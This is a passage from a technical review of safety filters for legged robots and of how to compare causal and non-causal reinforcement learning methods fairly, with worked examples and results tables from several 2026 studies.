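A safety filter changes only the policy's actions that it predicts are unsafe. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot. Five networks, called critics, learn from past runs to score how likely the robot is to stay upright over a short horizon, and the filter gives more weight to the lowest scores.

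Suppose that the score is now 0.9 and the lowest acceptable score is 0.5. The filter allows the score to lose at most half of the distance between the two in one step, so the next score must be at least 0.7. The policy proposes to walk at 1.0 m/s. The critics predict that this will reduce the score to 0.6, which is 0.1 too low, and that the score falls by 0.5 for each additional metre per second. The corrected action is

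$$u^* = u_0 + \frac{[\text{shortfall}]_+}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; a$$

where $u_0$ is the proposed action, $a$ is the effect of the action on the score, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the critics and $\lambda$ is a setting. The plus sign means that a negative shortfall counts as zero. Ju and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which makes the term with $\sigma$ negligible here. The correction is $0.1 / 0.25 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$, so the robot walks at 0.8 m/s and its predicted score is exactly 0.7.

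The filter depends on its model's prediction. Suppose the floor is icy but the model assumes a dry one. The model might predict a score of 0.75 for the proposed speed when the true figure is 0.3, and the filter would then do nothing. Or braking might make the feet slip, so that the true effect of speed has the opposite sign from the one in the model. By slowing the robot to 0.8 m/s, the filter would then lower the score from 0.6 to 0.5.

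Ju and colleagues observed another kind of error when they gave the filter a standard physics model and tested the robot on uneven ground with strong pushes. The model predicted that the score would drop to about 0.5 while the true score stayed close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. A version that learned the effect of actions directly from recorded runs handled pushes and rough ground better, but frequent noise in the actions worse. Its critics also labelled 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground, where they had trained, and 18% on uneven ground. Even so, robots with this filter stayed up more often than robots trained with domain randomisation alone in all four simulated settings.

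*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) calculates the safety margin instead of learning it. A four-legged robot steers between obstacles using laser range readings. Before each command, a safety filter predicts what would happen if the robot started braking now. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against 120 range readings, and changes the command if the robot would have too little room to stop. The policy trains with this filter in place. The table gives success rates in three new simulated layouts with increasingly large shifts, and on two real courses with 30 trials each.

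| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 34% | 21% | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| Filter that checks only the present | 69% | 48% | 34% | 57% | 17% |
| SEA-Nav, an existing navigation method | 94% | 51% | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| SAFTER | 99% | 89% | 61% | 73% | 77% |

SAFTER's lead on the first real course is small enough to be chance, since another existing method scored 63% there, but its lead on the second course is too large to be chance. The filter also improved what the policy learned. When Cinun and Hu kept the filter's corrections but trained the policy as if small changes in its commands passed through the filter unaltered, success under the large shift fell from 61% to 6%.

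SAFTER has a safety theorem, but about a quarter of its real-world trials failed. The theorem covers a simplified robot that updates its commands continuously. It leaves out hidden or moving obstacles, noisy range readings, and legs that don't follow the commanded speed.

Neither study describes its filter as causal, but SAFTER's stopping calculation relies on a mechanism that stays the same when the obstacles are rearranged. Causal methods are designed to find this kind of relation, though here the engineers specified it themselves.

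### What a fair comparison needs

To show that causal structure helps, researchers have to give both methods the same amount of data, the same control over the simulator and the same prior knowledge. The data count should include any simulator runs that the causal method uses to find its graph. If one method can recolour a block at will, the other should train on blocks whose colours vary independently. Prior knowledge includes information such as a list of objects and their true positions.

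Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers try 20 settings for one method and keep the best result, but try only one setting for the other, the first will lead by about 9 points on average. Mozifian and colleagues list the best settings for IBIT on each task and say methods of this kind are sensitive to them, but they don't say how they tuned DrQ.

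| Causal method | Non-causal comparator | What stands in the way of a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IBIT (Mozifian and colleagues) | DrQ | unknown tuning of DrQ; only the best policies ran on the real arm |
| GRADER | the same method with every link switched on | no version trained with the paired variables drawn independently |
| RSC-SAC | SAC and six robust methods | no version trained with the paired variables drawn independently |
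| CREST | policy with all 70 inputs | additional simulator runs to choose the inputs; no comparator with a penalty on unneeded inputs |
| CausalCF | agents without the appended vector | additional recordings of a skilled policy and blocks of varied mass |

None of these five comparisons clearly meets every condition. GRADER's comes closest, because its two versions differ only in the graph. But it does not show whether a graph still helps after designers have removed the misleading correlation by randomising, the method a roboticist with a simulator would try first.

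Cinun and Hu's study is a useful model for causal studies, although it contains no causal method. Their own SAC-based policies all had the same network sizes and training data limit, with five seeds each, so the differences between them come mostly from the filter. A causal study could add three groups: independent randomisation alone, the same randomisation with a causal objective, and the same randomisation with an ordinary penalty on unneeded inputs.

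### Whether variation is enough

On one view, varied training is enough and a separate causal module is redundant. A causal learner needs interventions, and a simulator that randomises colour, mass and friction independently supplies millions of them. Mozifian and colleagues' first theorem formalises this for a simple case. Richens and Everitt's result also supports this view, since it applies however designers trained the policy.

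The opposing argument is that randomisation rarely produces some of the combinations that cause failures. Suppose a simulator draws ten settings independently and a robot falls only when five particular ones are all in their worst tenth. That happens once in 100,000 episodes on average, so a policy that trains for 200,000 episodes will encounter it about twice. Widening the ranges doesn't make this combination more common and can make the task too hard to learn, as may have happened to the CausalWorld agents that trained with everything varying at once. Knowing how the variables interact avoids the problem. For example, an engineer who has the formula for a sliding block can measure mass on one block and friction on another, then calculate the push needed for a heavy block on a slippery floor, even if no robot has tried that combination. SAFTER does something similar with stopping distances.

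The second argument is convincing for structure that engineers already know, but weaker for structure that a program has to learn, because the program learns from the same simulated episodes. If two variables interact only in a rare combination, a learned graph will probably lack that link, as CDL's graphs lacked many of the links from rarely touched cubes to the arm.

Neither approach covers an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the drop in a legged robot's battery voltage under load. A causal graph learned from the simulations has no arrow for it. An engineer who knows about the drop can add it to the simulator, the graph or the filter's model, and adding it to the simulator needs no causal method.
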